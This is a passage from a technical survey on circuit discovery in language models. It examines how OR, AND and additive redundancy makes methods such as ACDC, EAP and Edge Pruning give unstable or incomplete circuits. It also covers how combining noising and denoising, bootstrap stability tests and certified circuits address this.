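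EAP-IG should do better on this gate because it averages the slope between the corrupted and the clean state. As the sum goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and each edge gets a score of magnitude ½. With $m$ branches, the magnitude is $1/m$. Every branch therefore gets a nonzero score, but in a large gate that score can still fall below the cutoff.

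### How much overlap redundancy predicts

The estimate below is a simple calculation, not a published result. Suppose a network's mechanism for a task consists of edges that every faithful circuit needs and $n$ separate OR gates with $m$ branches each. A minimal circuit keeps one branch per gate, so there are $m^n$ equally faithful minimal circuits. With ten gates of two branches each, there are 1,024.

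If two runs choose branches independently and at random, they agree on an average of $n/m$ gates. Each circuit has $c+n$ edges, so the expected IoU is approximately

$$\text{IoU} \approx \frac{c + n/m}{c + 2n - n/m}.$$

With 40 fixed edges and ten two-branch gates, the average overlap is 45/55, or 0.82. With no fixed edges, two-branch gates give an average overlap of one third. Redundancy alone can produce lower averages only if the gates have more branches. Without fixed edges, the formula reduces to $1/(2m-1)$, which is 0.2 for three branches and 0.07 for eight.

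Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks, changing nothing else, and compared all 66 pairs of circuits per task. Sparsity and KL divergence hardly varied. The IoU was generally between 0.5 and 0.7, whereas two random circuits the same size as those for the IOI task would have an IoU of about 0.01. If two-branch gates caused all of the disagreement, about 35% of each circuit's edges would come from such gates at an IoU of 0.7, and about 67% at an IoU of 0.5.

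The same paper has more direct evidence of missing backups. For each edge in a circuit, the researchers compared the effects of removing it from the full model and from the circuit. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. But some edges that made no difference to the model made a small difference to the circuit, as one would expect if the model had a second branch that the circuit lacked. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with the related possibility that the full model repairs itself and the circuit does not.

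Overlap can also be low without redundancy. Suppose each circuit in the first example also includes 50 useless edges, chosen at random from a graph of 32,000. The two circuits will share almost none of these edges, so the union grows by about 100 and the IoU falls from 0.82 to 0.29. This can easily happen when the researcher fixes the number of edges in advance and the task needs fewer.

The calculation also assumes that each choice swaps a single edge. In practice, a branch can be a whole pathway, and swapping one head for another also swaps the edges that feed them. Edge Pruning makes such joint swaps more likely because it also masks nodes, and switching a node off removes all its outgoing edges. Longer branches leave the one-third average for two-branch gates roughly intact, but they make the overlap vary more between pairs. With one gate, two long branches and no fixed edges, half of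 all pairs would be identical and the other half would share nothing. A very low minimum IoU is therefore weaker evidence against a simple OR gate than a very low average.

### Search order, loss function and starting values

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) repeated several discovery methods on GPT-2 small while changing only details that should not matter. For ACDC, it shuffled the order in which the search visited the attention heads within each layer. This order is arbitrary, because renumbering the heads in a layer does not change the model's function. Yet on the IOI task, with the threshold held fixed, only 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run appeared in every run. The search still went through the layers in the usual order, so the experiment probably understates how much ACDC's result depends on order.

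When Edge Pruning was run with different random seeds and the usual KL loss, the lowest IoU between any two IOI circuits was 0.34. With a loss that measured only task performance, the lowest IoU fell to 0.064. On a task of completing Python documentation, it was 0.344 with the KL loss and 0.109 with the task loss. Average IOI accuracy was higher with the task loss (98.65%) than with the KL loss (96.95%).

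Chen, Jin and colleagues suggest that the KL loss gives more consistent circuits because it makes them match the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Two branches may be interchangeable for choosing "Mary" over "John" but affect the probabilities of other words differently. In that case, they act as an OR gate under the task loss, but removing either one can increase the KL loss, which favors keeping both.

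They also ran DiscoGP 20 times from different random starting values. DiscoGP is another learned-mask method, but it sets removed edges to zero, so the circuit has to perform the task without help from corrupted activations. The table compares the IOI results. Its last column, a new calculation, divides the number of edges that appear in some runs but not all by the average number of such edges in one circuit.

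| Method | Average edges | In every run | In any run | Alternatives per variable edge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 | 2.4 |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 3.5 |
| Edge Pruning, KL loss | 499 | 226 | 787 | 2.1 |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 320 | 35 | 644 | 2.1 |
| DiscoGP, zero ablation | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 6.8 |

If OR gates with single-edge branches caused all the variation, the last column would estimate the number of branches per gate. It would be a low estimate, because a few runs may not reveal every branch. The results for ACDC with interchange ablation and both versions of Edge Pruning are consistent with gates of two or three branches.

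The lowest IoU under the task loss, 0.064, is harder to explain. With 35 fixed edges and about 285 independent choices between two branches, the IoU should average about 0.38, and hardly any pair should fall far below that. The choices may be linked, so that a run tends to swap one long pathway for another. Or the circuits may differ greatly in size. A circuit of 40 edges that lies entirely inside one of 600 has an IoU of only 0.067 with it, but the published table gives only average sizes, so we can't check whether such pairs occurred.

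The two zero-ablation rows have the most alternatives, plausibly because a circuit under zero ablation must supply everything the later layers need, including generic signals that a corrupted run would normally provide. Many different edges may be able to supply those signals without helping to choose a name. The redundancy would then be in supplying generic signals rather than in identifying the indirect object.

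DiscoGP's 20 runs have only 20 edges in common, which Chen, Jin and colleagues interpret as evidence against a common core. They add that a penalty on shared edges reduces this number to 11. But appearing in all 20 runs is a strict test, because an edge that each run includes with a probability of 90% has only a 12% chance of passing it. The total number of edges used also suggests that the runs draw on a limited pool. Together they used 6,560 different edges, while 20 random sets of 987 edges would cover about 15,000.

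### Variation that comes from the data

When several edges feed an OR gate, any one of them is enough, so pruning can keep a different one on each run even with unlimited data. With a small sample, the edge scores are also uncertain, so an edge near the cutoff can be kept in one run and pruned in another even if it has no substitute.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much of this variation exists before any pruning. They corrupted each edge of GPT-2 small and recorded the exact effect on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. EAP's approximations of these effects were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

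Averaging over prompts reduces this noise considerably. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a discovery method then applies a hard cutoff, and many edges may score just above or below it. Small errors in the scores can therefore greatly change which edges are selected.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change in practice using the bootstrap, which builds new datasets by drawing from the original one with replacement. Each new dataset is the same size as the original but leaves out about 37% of its distinct prompts on average. They built 100 such datasets for each of three tasks and reran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average IoU between the resulting circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, although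 the paraphrase average leaves out one of the three tasks.

The bootstrap result alone is poor evidence that a task has many equally good circuits. Many of the bootstrapped circuits failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, so differences between them don't show that the behaviour has several explanations. On average, a bootstrapped circuit gave a different answer from the model on 44% of inputs. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs.

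Differences in circuit size also exaggerate some of the reported instability. On the task of completing a date with a later year, changing two settings of EAP-IG in the same Llama model produced a circuit with an IoU of 0.086 with the reference circuit. The two circuits shared three edges, but one had 10 edges and the other had 28, so the IoU could not have exceeded 0.36. Even allowing for size, this is a small overlap for two versions of one method. Both circuits agreed with the model on about 80% of inputs.

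In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrap runs sometimes formed separate clusters instead of a single spread. Two competing branches could produce this pattern, since pairs of runs that kept the same branch would overlap more than pairs that kept different ones. Méloux and colleagues note that several distinct circuits might explain the clusters, but so might a few borderline edges. They distinguish non-identifiability, where even infinite data would not single out one circuit, from estimator instability, where the circuit changes when the data or settings change. Their experiments establish estimator instability, which does not prove non-identifiability.

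A test with EAP also suggests that OR gates are not the only cause. Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. The circuits changed, and they overlapped less as EAP was allowed to keep more edges. EAP has no random seed or search order, and it misses both branches of a strict OR gate, so a free choice between branches cannot explain the change. More likely, the additional edges have smaller scores that are closer together, so a slight change in the prompts is enough to reorder them. The model may also process some names differently from others.

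### Variation that comes from the question

Some changes to an experiment alter what it measures, so the circuit ought to change. In the ACDC runs above, replacing interchange ablation with zero ablation increased the average circuit size from 353 to 2,195 edges. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to prompt embeddings and found that the circuits in GPT-2 small depended on the amount of noise. The consistency between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2. Small amounts of noise show which edges respond to slight disturbances, while large amounts may push the network into states that normal prompts never produce.

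The choice of metric and ablation also affects how good a circuit appears. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Miller and colleagues (2024) found common faithfulness metrics are not robust to such choices. Two research groups may therefore report different circuits even if they use the same search method, because each keeps whichever circuit passes its own faithfulness test.

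Prompts that look like examples of one task can also require different computations. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and identifies what makes each one attend to a particular token. It splits the head's input into small signals from earlier components and removes the strongest ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the procedure repeats for the heads that sent them.

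The circuits formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, a circuit's cluster depended strongly on the order of the two names, and in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes in wording. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, which indicates that the model has different ways of identifying the right name. A dataset with mostly one name order can yield a different circuit from a dataset with mostly the other because the model treats the two orders differently.

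OR gates are unlikely to have created these clusters. ACC++ keeps removing signals until the head stops attending to the token, so if either of two signals is enough to keep the head attending to it, ACC++ has to remove both. For a single head, this works like the removal test for completeness. ACC++ also doesn't use a random seed to choose between signals.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how consistent circuits are across individual examples on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG to select the 10% of components with the highest scores as that example's circuit. They formed a task circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9% when they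 were individual MLP neurons.

The difference can arise even if neurons are not mostly interchangeable. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons but at most 1,188 heads and MLPs, so different examples can use different neurons within the same MLP. On most tasks, ablating the few recurring neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating the same number of random neurons.

High consistency can also be uninformative. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuit of another task. These circuits recur across examples partly because they contain large MLPs that the model needs for almost everything. The choice of method also affected the circuit more than the choice of task in these experiments. Circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and relevance patching, another attribution method, had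 an average IoU of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56.

### Combining several runs

Since one run can be misleading, researchers often combine several. The simplest rule is to keep the components that most runs select, as Li and Subramani do across examples. This removes edges selected by chance, but it can also remove edges that redundancy makes hard to find.

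If each run keeps one of an OR gate's $m$ branches at random, each branch appears in about $1/m$ of the runs. Combining the runs by keeping only edges that appear in more than half of them will usually remove every branch of a gate with three or more. With two branches, each appears in about half of the runs, so small fluctuations decide which one is kept, or whether either is. The combined circuit may be less faithful than the individual circuits, because each of those had a working branch.

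Taking the union of all runs avoids this problem if there are enough runs. For one two-branch gate, $R$ runs find both branches with probability $1 - 2^{1-R}$. For ten such gates, five runs find all 20 branches 52% of the time, and ten runs find them all 98% of the time. The union also keeps every edge that any run included by accident, and it misses branches that the method never selects, such as ones that a fixed search order always removes.

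Reporting how often each edge appears across runs would therefore be more informative. In the idealised case, necessary edges appear in every run, each branch of a two-way gate appears in about half, and useless edges appear in very few. Each run would also contain exactly one of the gate's two branches. Two unrelated borderline edges might each appear in half of the runs as well, but they would sometimes appear together and sometimes both be absent. Checking which pairs of edges appear together could therefore help separate redundancy from noise, although linked choices and partial redundancy would blur the pattern.

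Méloux and colleagues also recommend reporting variation instead of a single circuit. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average IoU is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Under the earlier formula, a circuit would fail this standard, even with perfectly accurate scores, if more than about 22% of its edges came from two-branch OR gates and the choice of branch changed with the sample. But a method that always dropped the same branches could pass while leaving out every backup.

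### What a stability guarantee covers

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani and colleagues use voting to obtain a formal guarantee. They repeatedly delete a random part of the dataset, run an existing discovery method on the rest and record how often it selects each component. Their method certifies a component as part of the circuit if its probability of selection exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and as outside the circuit if its probability of exclusion exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise, it abstains and leaves the component out.

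With high confidence, every certified decision then stays the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each example. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the guarantee covers five edits. It is expensive in data, because each run then sees only about a tenth of the examples. If each run instead deletes half of the examples, the formula gives $r = 0$ for every permitted $\tau$. A guarantee against five edits requires deleting more than 87% of the examples in each run.

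Anani and colleagues tested the approach on image models and on GPT-2 small, where they used EAP-IG as the underlying method. The certified language circuits had up to 80% fewer edges and were at least as accurate. This suggests many edges EAP-IG normally selects depend on the particular sample and contribute little. Anani and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues as evidence that circuits change markedly when prompts are paraphrased, but in that study circuits overlapped more on average under paraphrasing than under the other two kinds of data change. The bootstrap results better support their concern about the dataset.

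The guarantee concerns changes to the dataset, so it does not remove the free choice at an OR gate. If ACDC always visits the edges in the same order and always keeps $A_2$, the procedure can certify $A_2$ as inside the circuit and $A_1$ as outside. A different search order could reverse the certificates. If the choice changes with the data, both edges may have a selection probability near one half. The method will then abstain on both, leaving neither branch in the circuit even though the model needs one.

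*Certified Circuits* also describes concurrent work that certifies a different property: how a fixed circuit behaves when its inputs change slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* takes this approach. It proves that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's throughout a continuous region around an input, rather than testing the circuit on sampled inputs. In its experiments, all the circuits found this way were robust across the region, while many circuits of similar size found by sampling were not. Such a proof rules out some circuits that appear faithful only on the tested inputs, but two circuits that each contain a different branch of the same OR gate could both be certified.

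## Combining noising and denoising to recover whole gates

Merging many runs can recover some of the branches that one run leaves out, but not a branch that the method never selects. Chen and colleagues instead change the test that decides whether an edge stays. Noising one edge at a time misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, so they apply both and combine the results. This takes at most twice as much computation as the original method.

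### The joint objective

A noising search looks for edges that reproduce the model's clean output when every other edge carries corrupted activations. The denoising search swaps the roles. The circuit's edges carry corrupted activations, all other edges carry clean ones, and the output should match the model's output on the corrupted prompt. The joint objective adds the two:

$$\arg\min_{\mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\big[ D\big(p_{\mathcal{G}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{C}}(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) + D\big(p_{\mathcal{G}}(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{C}}(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}, x)\big) \big],$$

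subject to a minimum sparsity. Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one, and $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the corresponding outputs.

A circuit that includes only one edge of an AND gate fails the first term because the gate requires both edges. If the circuit includes only one edge of an OR gate, it fails the second term because the edge outside the circuit still delivers a clean activation and keeps the gate on. Only a circuit with every edge of both gates satisfies both terms.

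The second term is close to the removal test for completeness, because corrupting the circuit's edges and leaving the rest clean is the same as removing the circuit from the model. The removal test rewards an output far from the clean one, while the second term rewards an output near the corrupted one. Chen and colleagues considered adding the removal score directly to the search, but decided against it because they considered the score incompatible with greedy methods and unable to distinguish the gate types. The first reason is doubtful, since their own version of ACDC evaluates a very similar quantity edge by edge.

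### Three implementations

In ACDC, the search keeps two partly pruned versions of the model. In $H^{\text{Ns}}$, the prompt is clean and removed edges carry corrupted activations. In $H^{\text{Dn}}$, the prompt is corrupted and removed edges carry clean ones. The search removes an edge for good if the two changes in KL divergence sum to less than the threshold:

$$\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_{\text{clean}} \| H^{\text{Ns}}_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_{\text{clean}} \| H^{\text{Ns}})\big] + \big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_{\text{corr}} \| H^{\text{Dn}}_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_{\text{corr}} \| H^{\text{Dn}})\big] < \tau.$$

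In the toy OR gate, removing $A_1 \to B$ leaves the noising run unchanged but switches the receiver on in the denoising run. The sum of the two effects exceeds the threshold, so the search keeps the edge. Testing $A_2 \to B$ gives the same result, so the search keeps both edges regardless of which it tests first.

For EAP, let $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{corr}}$ be the gradients of the metric with respect to an edge's activations $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$. The combined score is

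$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}(g_{\text{clean}} + g_{\text{corr}}).$$

The paper's formula for the denoising half has the wrong sign. Denoising moves the activation from $e_{\text{corr}}$ to $e_{\text{clean}}$, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives $(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})^{\top} g_{\text{corr}}$, but the paper prints $(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} g_{\text{corr}}$. The combined score still needs the printed sign, because the correct one can make the two halves cancel. Suppose an ADDER edge goes from 1 to 0 under corruption and the metric has slope 1 in both runs. Noising changes the metric by −1 and denoising by +1, so the correctly signed estimates sum to zero and the edge is discarded, while the printed formula gives −2. A reimplementation can avoid this cancellation by keeping the printed sum or adding absolute values.

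The combined score also resembles EAP-IG, but it uses the gradients only at the clean and corrupted ends. In a toy OR gate with $m$ branches, the slope is 0 at the clean end and 1 at the corrupted end, so the average is ½ for any $m$, while the EAP-IG score shrinks to $1/m$.

With Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues train a noising mask and a denoising mask separately and average them, because they found that training one mask on the joint objective can make the gradients of its two terms interfere. In a two-branch OR gate, the noising mask is 1 for one edge and 0 for the other, and the denoising mask is 1 for both. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the branch that noising missed ranks below the other, and its score equals the usual cutoff of 0.5.

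### Completeness and faithfulness in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the three versions on the IOI task, the greater-than task (completing a date with a later year) and an agreement task. In the agreement task, the correct completion of "Many girls insulted" is "themselves", while the corrupted prompt uses "girl" and its correct completion is "herself". The corrupted IOI prompts replace the second "John" with "Alice". The researchers compared equal-sized circuits at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges.

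The combined circuits did better than the noising circuits on the removal test. The accuracies below are for the IOI task after removing a 1,000-edge circuit, so lower accuracy indicates a more complete circuit.

| Method | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

EAP improved most, as expected, since it is the method that finds no OR edges under noising. With 5,000 edges, its accuracy after removal fell from 0.29 to 0.09. Denoising alone accounts for most of the gain in every row. The remaining gap between denoising and the combined method is small compared with the one-decimal precision of the reported error margins.

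Part of the gain is expected because the second term of the objective closely resembles the test. The older incompleteness score, which compares the circuit and the model after the same knockouts, is more independent evidence. Lower scores are better. With 30 sampled knockouts of two to five nodes, the existing methods scored between 1.2 and 1.6, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.7, and the combined method scored 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Chen and colleagues report these numbers to show that the older score is noisy, but the gap between the methods is larger than these standard deviations. However, even a five-node knockout is too small to remove all eight backup name movers.

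Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning, while circuits found by denoising alone were clearly less faithful. For EAP, the combined circuits were much more faithful than the noising circuits. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues said their main limitation was the lack of a significant overall difference, which made it hard to show directly that the method was superior.

A small unlearning experiment, aimed at stopping a model from giving harmful responses, also tested the combined method. Removing the circuit for those responses lowered accuracy on them from 92.74% to 29.17% with EAP, 31.44% with Edge Pruning and 13.21% with the combined method. The experiment did not measure which other abilities the model lost.

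### How much run-to-run variation disappears

If OR gates cause circuits to vary between runs, finding every branch should make them more alike. To test this, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and computed the average Hamming distance between pairs, which is the number of edges that appear in only one of the two. They then subtracted the distance for combined circuits from the distance for noising circuits. With 1,000 edges, the reductions were:

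| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IOI | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| Greater-than | 23.6 | 4.4 | 97.5 |
| Agreement | 19.7 | 5.7 | 108.2 |

The combined circuits varied less than the noising circuits for every method, task and size. But the published table lists only the reductions, not the original variation, so we can't tell from it what share of the instability OR gates cause. A reduction of 89.6 would be most of the variation if the noising circuits differed by 100 edges, but little of it if they differed by 1,000.

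A rough estimate is possible for Edge Pruning, though the paper does not give one. Bhaskar and colleagues found that its circuits had an IoU of 0.5 to 0.7 when only the seed changed. Two 1,000-edge circuits differ by 667 edges at an IoU of 0.5 and by 353 at 0.7, so the IOI reduction would be 13% to 25% of the distance. The estimate assumes that Chen and colleagues' settings give the same overlap.

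Even that reduction may not come from OR gates, because averaging two masks reduces noise whatever the masks measure. If their errors are independent and equally large, averaging cuts the error by about 29%. If scores are also spread evenly around the cutoff, about 29% fewer edges flip between runs. Trained masks cluster near 0 and 1, so the true figure may be quite different, but averaging alone could plausibly explain the whole effect. Averaging two noising masks from different seeds would be the natural control.

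Chen and colleagues observe that the reduction grows with circuit size and attribute this to larger circuits containing more OR gates. For Edge Pruning on the IOI task, it grows from 8.4 edges in a 100-edge circuit to 509.5 in a 5,000-edge circuit. But it stays between 8% and 10% of the circuit at all six sizes, so the growth may reflect only the larger number of edges.

Additive pathways can also produce several faithful circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues consider a simplified transformer in which every edge affects the output linearly. They prove that if two mostly different sets of edges make nearly the same total contribution, each set can preserve the model's accuracy. The proof does not require an OR gate, so finding every OR edge would not necessarily leave a single circuit.

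### Labelling edges by set difference

A noising circuit $\mathcal{C}_{\text{Ns}}$ should contain AND and ADDER edges, and a denoising circuit $\mathcal{C}_{\text{Dn}}$ should contain OR and ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues therefore label each edge by where it appears:

- An edge in $\mathcal{C}_{\text{Ns}}$ only is an AND edge.
- An edge in $\mathcal{C}_{\text{Dn}}$ only is an OR edge.
- An edge in both is an ADDER edge.

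The labels are meaningful only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit has 140 edges and the denoising circuit has 100, at least 40 edges receive the AND label, and some of them may be ADDER edges that the denoising circuit left out only because it was smaller. An oversized denoising circuit creates false OR edges in the same way.

To choose the sizes, Chen and colleagues define a misalignment score for each of the two labels. The one for AND edges is

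$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[D(\mathcal{C}_{\text{AND}} \setminus i \,\|\, \mathcal{C}_{\text{AND}} \setminus \{i,j\})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{i^*,j^*}\big[D(\mathcal{C}^*_{\text{AND}} \setminus i^* \,\|\, \mathcal{C}^*_{\text{AND}} \setminus \{i^*,j^*\})\big],$$

where $i$ and $j$ enter the same receiver and $\mathcal{C}^*_{\text{AND}}$ is the AND set after the deletion of some of its edges. The first term measures how much a second removal changes the output. In a true AND gate it changes nothing, so a large value suggests that ADDER edges have slipped in. The OR score compares the change after removing one edge with the change after removing two, plus a constant of 1.5 that keeps it positive. The sum of the scores was lowest when the noising circuit was 3% to 12% larger than the denoising one, so Chen and colleagues treated equal sizes as optimal.

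They then checked the labels on the IOI task by removing one or two edges with the same label from the same receiver, 30 times per receiver. The paper reports how much of the effect on the output, in KL divergence, survives each removal. Subtracting from the intact value gives the damage:

| Label | Remove first edge | Remove second edge | Remove both | Interaction term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
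| AND | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | +0.03 |

These pairs are nearly ideal gates, whereas the interaction between the name movers and their backups is only about half of their joint damage. The single removals are weak evidence for the labels, because building the noising circuit already involved sorting edges by much the same measure. The double removals are more informative, because neither circuit was built by directly testing whether a second removal adds damage.

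### Edges that receive the wrong label

Chen and colleagues' analysis of the discovery methods implies that the labelling rule mislabels one edge of every OR gate and every AND gate as ADDER, though they do not draw this conclusion. Under noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning keep one edge of each OR gate, while under denoising they keep all of them. The edge that noising keeps is therefore in both circuits, so the rule labels it ADDER. The same happens to one edge of each AND gate, because under denoising both methods keep only one.

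Suppose a network has 10 AND gates and 10 OR gates, each with two edges, and no ADDER gates. The rule labels 10 edges as AND, 10 as OR and 20 as ADDER, so half of the labels are wrong. EAP avoids this error in the toy model because its noising circuit contains no OR edges and its denoising circuit contains no AND edges.

The flaw also makes the OR row of the removal test puzzling. With ACDC or Edge Pruning, the edges labelled OR never include every branch of a strict OR gate, so removing two of them should leave at least one branch working, but in the table the effect disappears completely. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the receiver having no clean input left, which suggests that the other branches were already corrupted or that the edges do not form strict gates.

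With a small change, the combined ACDC search would correctly label both edges of the toy OR gate. It would compare the noising and denoising terms for each edge instead of comparing two finished circuits. This would work because the search keeps every branch, so it tests each edge while the alternatives are still in place.

Combining noising and denoising would not help with a receiver that needs any two of three inputs. Removing one input from the clean run leaves two, so the output does not change. Restoring one in the corrupted run does not change it either, because one input is not enough. The combined ACDC search therefore discards the first edge it visits and keeps the other two. The resulting circuit is faithful and passes the removal test but omits a working branch. The older completeness criterion detects the omission because knocking out one of the circuit's two edges makes the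 circuit fail, while the full model still has the two inputs it needs.

In the final version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as exclusive-or, whose logic cannot be captured by comparing two circuits. They add that their three gate types cover all edges of the circuits they construct. This is true by definition, because every edge in the union of two sets belongs to the first only, the second only or both, so it is not evidence that the model computes with three kinds of gate.

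### What the gates connect

Chen and colleagues labelled the edges of an ACDC circuit for the IOI task and looked up the known function of each head. Receivers of AND edges almost always took input from heads with different functions. For instance, a name mover needed both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR edges into one receiver came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This pattern is expected if OR gates connect interchangeable parts, and it supports the labels because the set-difference rule does not use head functions.

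One of the AND gates differs from the circuit found by hand. Chen and colleagues report that induction heads need both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the duplicate-token heads as working in parallel with the induction heads.

ADDER edges often came from MLPs and combined early components with late ones. They also spanned the most layers, while OR edges spanned the fewest. The edges from the three name movers to the output were ADDER edges. This is expected because the backup name movers respond when a whole name mover is removed, but not when only its edge to the output is removed. A method that tests edges may therefore miss the best-known redundancy in the IOI circuit.

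Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates contributed most to the output, both as whole gates and on average per edge, while AND and OR gates contributed similar amounts. The labelling rule alone could produce this ranking, because an ADDER edge has to be selected under both noising and denoising, which favours edges with large effects.

### Proportions that follow the method

The number of edges of each type depended on the discovery method. The table lists the sizes of the three groups, from smallest to largest, in combined circuits of 1,000 edges.

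| Method | IOI | Greater-than | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 259, 312, 429 | 243, 356, 401 | 249, 335, 416 |
| EAP | 246, 321, 433 | 176, 306, 518 | 159, 314, 527 |
| Edge Pruning | 173, 222, 605 | 169, 214, 617 | 179, 194, 627 |

ADDER edges are the largest group for Edge Pruning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the learned mask, which rewards the effect of each edge, while several edges in an AND or OR gate share one effect. ACDC keeps every edge above a threshold without ranking them, which Chen and colleagues say makes its groups more even.

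The proportions change more between methods than between tasks, although the model is the same. This is surprising because Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising agreed much more closely on subject–verb agreement than on the IOI task with three names. If the labels described the model, the agreement circuits should contain far fewer AND and OR edges than the IOI circuits, but the share of ADDER edges in Edge Pruning rises only from 60.5% to 62.7%. The comparison is imperfect, since one study used verbs and heads while the other used pronouns and edges.

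Arithmetic, again not in the paper, explains part of the pattern. If the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only in the noising circuit must equal the number found only in the denoising circuit. The rule then finds as many AND edges as OR edges in any model. Only the share of ADDER edges, which is the IoU of the two circuits, can vary.

The IoU between noising and denoising circuits can be low for reasons unrelated to gates. Edge Pruning's noising and denoising circuits for the IOI task have an IoU of about 0.6, which is within the range for noising circuits that differ only in their seed. Applying the same rule to two noising circuits would label 30% to 50% of their edges AND or OR, compared with 39.5% in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Some of the labels may therefore reflect only random differences between runs. Repeating the labelling with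 several seeds and keeping only the labels that recur would help to filter these out.

### Use on larger models

The same research group has since applied the labels to larger models. *CLUE* uses them to choose which components of Zephyr-7B and LLaMA2-7B to edit, and reports better forgetting and retention than earlier ways of choosing components. This is at best indirect support for the labels, because the method also relabels the ADDER gates and includes a two-stage training procedure.

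*Navigating by Old Maps* extracts labelled circuits from Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while updating only the 800 components marked as critical in its circuit. This gave higher accuracy than training the whole model, but no higher than updating 800 components chosen at random. They attribute the lack of improvement over random choice to the circuit changing during training. Updating a larger circuit did beat random choice.

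Both papers take the gate types as given. No independent group appears to have repeated the GPT-2 small experiments on a larger model, so the evidence that the labels identify real gates still comes from one model and three short tasks.

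## Finding backups by removing the primary components first

Even combining noising and denoising can miss the backup name movers when applied to edges, because the backups respond only to the loss of a whole head. Gong and colleagues instead assume that a researcher already knows some of the primary components. They remove those and look for whatever becomes more important.

### Why an idle backup looks irrelevant

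Suppose a primary path sends a signal $q$, which is 1 when the path is intact and 0 when it is gone. Two other components, $b$ and $n$, each have an activation of 1, and ablating either sets its activation to 0. In a one-logit version of the example that Gong and colleagues use in their proof, the logit of the right answer is

$$z = q + (1-q)\,a_b,$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$. Component $n$ has no influence at all.

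| Measurement | $b$ | $n$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activation, intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the logit, intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from ablation, intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from ablation, primary path removed | 1 | 0 |

Any score computed from the first three rows must give $b$ and $n$ the same value. Only the last row separates them.

The formula is an OR gate. Component $b$ never changes its own output here, so this is causal overdetermination, not preemption. The primary path is as hard to find as $b$, because while $b$ is in place, the primary path also has zero slope and ablating it also does no damage. A researcher would have to identify the primary path in some other way.

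The proof covers only scores that use information about one component at a time in the intact model, which excludes comparisons between components and scores that move the rest of the network away from its clean state. As with any OR gate, denoising can find $b$, and so can integrated gradients if they scale $q$ and $a_b$ up together.

### Scoring the growth in ablation effect

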